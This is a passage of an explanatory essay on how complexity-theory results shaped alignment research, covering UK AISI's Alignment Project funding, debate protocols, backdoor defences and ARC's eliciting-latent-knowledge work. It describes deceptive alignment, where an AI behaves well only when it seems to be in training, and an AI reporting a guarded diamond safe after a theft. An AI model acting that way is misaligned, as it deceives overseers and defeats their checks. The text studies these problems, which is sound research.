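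The list is good evidence that theorems shaped the questions about debate, but not that they made debate a priority. When UK AISI introduced the agenda, it warned that the amount of detail on each area largely reflected what its teams and collaborators had already worked on, and gave debate as an example. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeats that more detail doesn't mean greater importance.

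The Project opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). Irving's reason for wanting such work, quoted in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, was that alignment research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. That concern doesn't depend on any theorem, but one of the Project's advisers, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, gave a more mathematical reason on a UK AISI page. She said that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure.

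UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total funding by February 2026 | £27 million |
| OpenAI's contribution | £5.6 million |
| Applications | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlisted proposals | 101 |
| Funded projects | 60 |

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per project, with an average of £450,000. The announcement doesn't give a figure for complexity theory, so the £27 million total measures support for alignment research in general. Of the three projects it describes, one applies economic theory to AI incentives and another studies the algorithms that train models. The third, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, includes one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, much like a prover and a verifier.

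The UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round for that summer. The Project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

One result in debate theory clearly came out of the Project. Chen and colleagues credit the Project with supporting their July 2026 paper on single-prover protocols, *How to Avoid Debate*, and quote UK AISI's demand that interactive proofs relativise as part of their motivation. The grant didn't commit them to debate, as the title shows. *Mechanism design for alignment and control*, a 2026 paper cited by Holland and colleagues, is probably another output of the Project, because its title and authors closely match those of the economics project.

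Two other papers on debate theory have links to the Project's backers. Australia's industry department funded Holland and colleagues' work on hidden goals, and the British research agency ARIA supported one researcher on the learning-theory paper by Lechner and colleagues. Neither paper mentions a grant from the Project itself.

Chen and colleagues also write that the aim of relativisation led researchers to study debate. This is doubtful, because Irving and Simon Marshall's post setting out that requirement appeared in 2025, seven years after the original proposal. The need to treat human judgement as an oracle did shape the 2023 protocol, but Chen and colleagues may be reading a later justification back into the earlier decision to study debate.

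### Calls to change the assumptions

In October 2026 Li and colleagues used a lower bound to show that their protocol is close to the best possible when human judgement is treated as a black box. They concluded that this assumption "must be relaxed" for debate protocols to make further progress.

Li and colleagues suggest opening the black box, but they also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which would not require opening it. They think it implausible that anyone could open the box as fully as the proof of IP = PSPACE requires.

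A milder assumption might be enough, such as the learnable oracles that Chen and colleagues had proposed studying three months earlier. The lower bound is therefore another reason to study them.

In November 2026 Lechner and colleagues called for a different change. They argue that research on overseeing stronger AIs should centre on learning, and suggest studying debaters that cooperate instead of competing. They base this on their theorem that competing debaters can fail to learn where cooperating ones succeed. Both proposals are explicitly motivated by a specific result, but it is too early to tell whether other researchers will follow them.

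### Backdoors

The clearest statement of influence comes from research on backdoors, where Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their theorems motivated research on neutralising backdoors without detecting them. They outlined defences that a client might apply during training, after training, or when using the model, and showed that some of these defences had serious limits.

Two groups took up the problem in 2024. Christiano and colleagues studied whether a defender could recognise a trigger when it arrived. They say they chose this case because the 2022 paper had shown that backdoors can be undetectable to a defender who has only the model. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two new co-authors developed ways to recover correct answers from a model that might be backdoored. The subtitle of their paper, *Backdoor Removal without Detection*, closely matches the 2022 call, but Goldwasser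 and Vaikuntanathan had helped make that call, so the match is weaker evidence that the theorems persuaded anyone else. In 2025, Gluch and Goldwasser compared detection with mitigation.

The theorem determined how Christiano and colleagues posed their question more than what they studied. They used backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well only when it seems to be in training. Developers can monitor such an AI while people are using it, which the paper also gives as a reason to study how to recognise triggers as they arrive. That problem would therefore have been natural to study even without the theorem.

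UK AISI then drew on this work in its agenda. Christiano and colleagues had left open whether some natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and UK AISI lists this question as a central challenge. It also asks whether developers could use backdoors for safety, for example to stop a model from considering certain harmful plans.

The question spread partly through personal connections. Lincoln contributed to the early stages of the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues, Irving commented on drafts, and both Lincoln and Goldwasser now advise the Alignment Project. Because of these links, the papers and the agenda aren't independent evidence of influence, though the stated reason is no less credible.

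### From hidden knowledge to formal explanations

The Alignment Research Center adopted worst-case reasoning before it produced its formal results. Its researchers would propose a training method, then try to imagine any plausible case in which it failed. They used this approach in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI's internal predictions may reflect the theft, but if it has learned to say whatever a human viewer would believe, it will report that the diamond is safe.

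In 2022 the centre turned to explanations. If researchers could explain why the diamond normally appears on the screen, they could raise an alarm when it appeared for a different reason, such as a tampered camera. To make this precise, Christiano, Neyman and Mark Xu studied heuristic arguments, which assume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. The game about backdoor triggers followed in 2024 and the computational no-coincidence conjecture in 2025.

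This history suggests that complexity theory influenced the centre gradually, and that no single theorem changed its direction. A hardness result affected how Neyman could usefully word the conjecture, because a version that allowed the verifier no errors would have been equivalent to NP = co-NP. But the centre had decided years earlier to look for explanations, because it wanted to catch cases like the tampered camera.

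Staff moves explain less here than they do for debate. Christiano left the centre in 2024 and returned in 2026, and others continued the research on explanations while he was away. UK AISI also adopted some of the questions. In its agenda, it asks for a proof of the conjecture and for ways to estimate the probability of rare events without sampling, including algorithms too slow to use in practice.

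### Changing direction without a theorem

Anthropic's interpretability team stopped giving priority to a complete understanding of models in December 2026, and Lindsey explained the change in largely practical terms. Adolfi and colleagues had already proved that many searches for subnetworks are intractable in the worst case, but the team didn't give that as its reason. Its years of trying its methods on real models were more relevant to the decision than a theorem about all possible networks.

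In an October 2025 talk at UK AISI's alignment conference, Nayebi (2025) proposed using theorems to find the barriers that remain even in best-case settings, then designing practical strategies that avoid them. This is explicit evidence of complexity theory setting a research agenda, though only for one researcher's group.

The difference may partly reflect what each group could test. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, language models were too weak to argue about hard questions, so a theorem or a debate between people was the best test available. Interpretability researchers already had networks to examine, so they could find out directly which methods worked.
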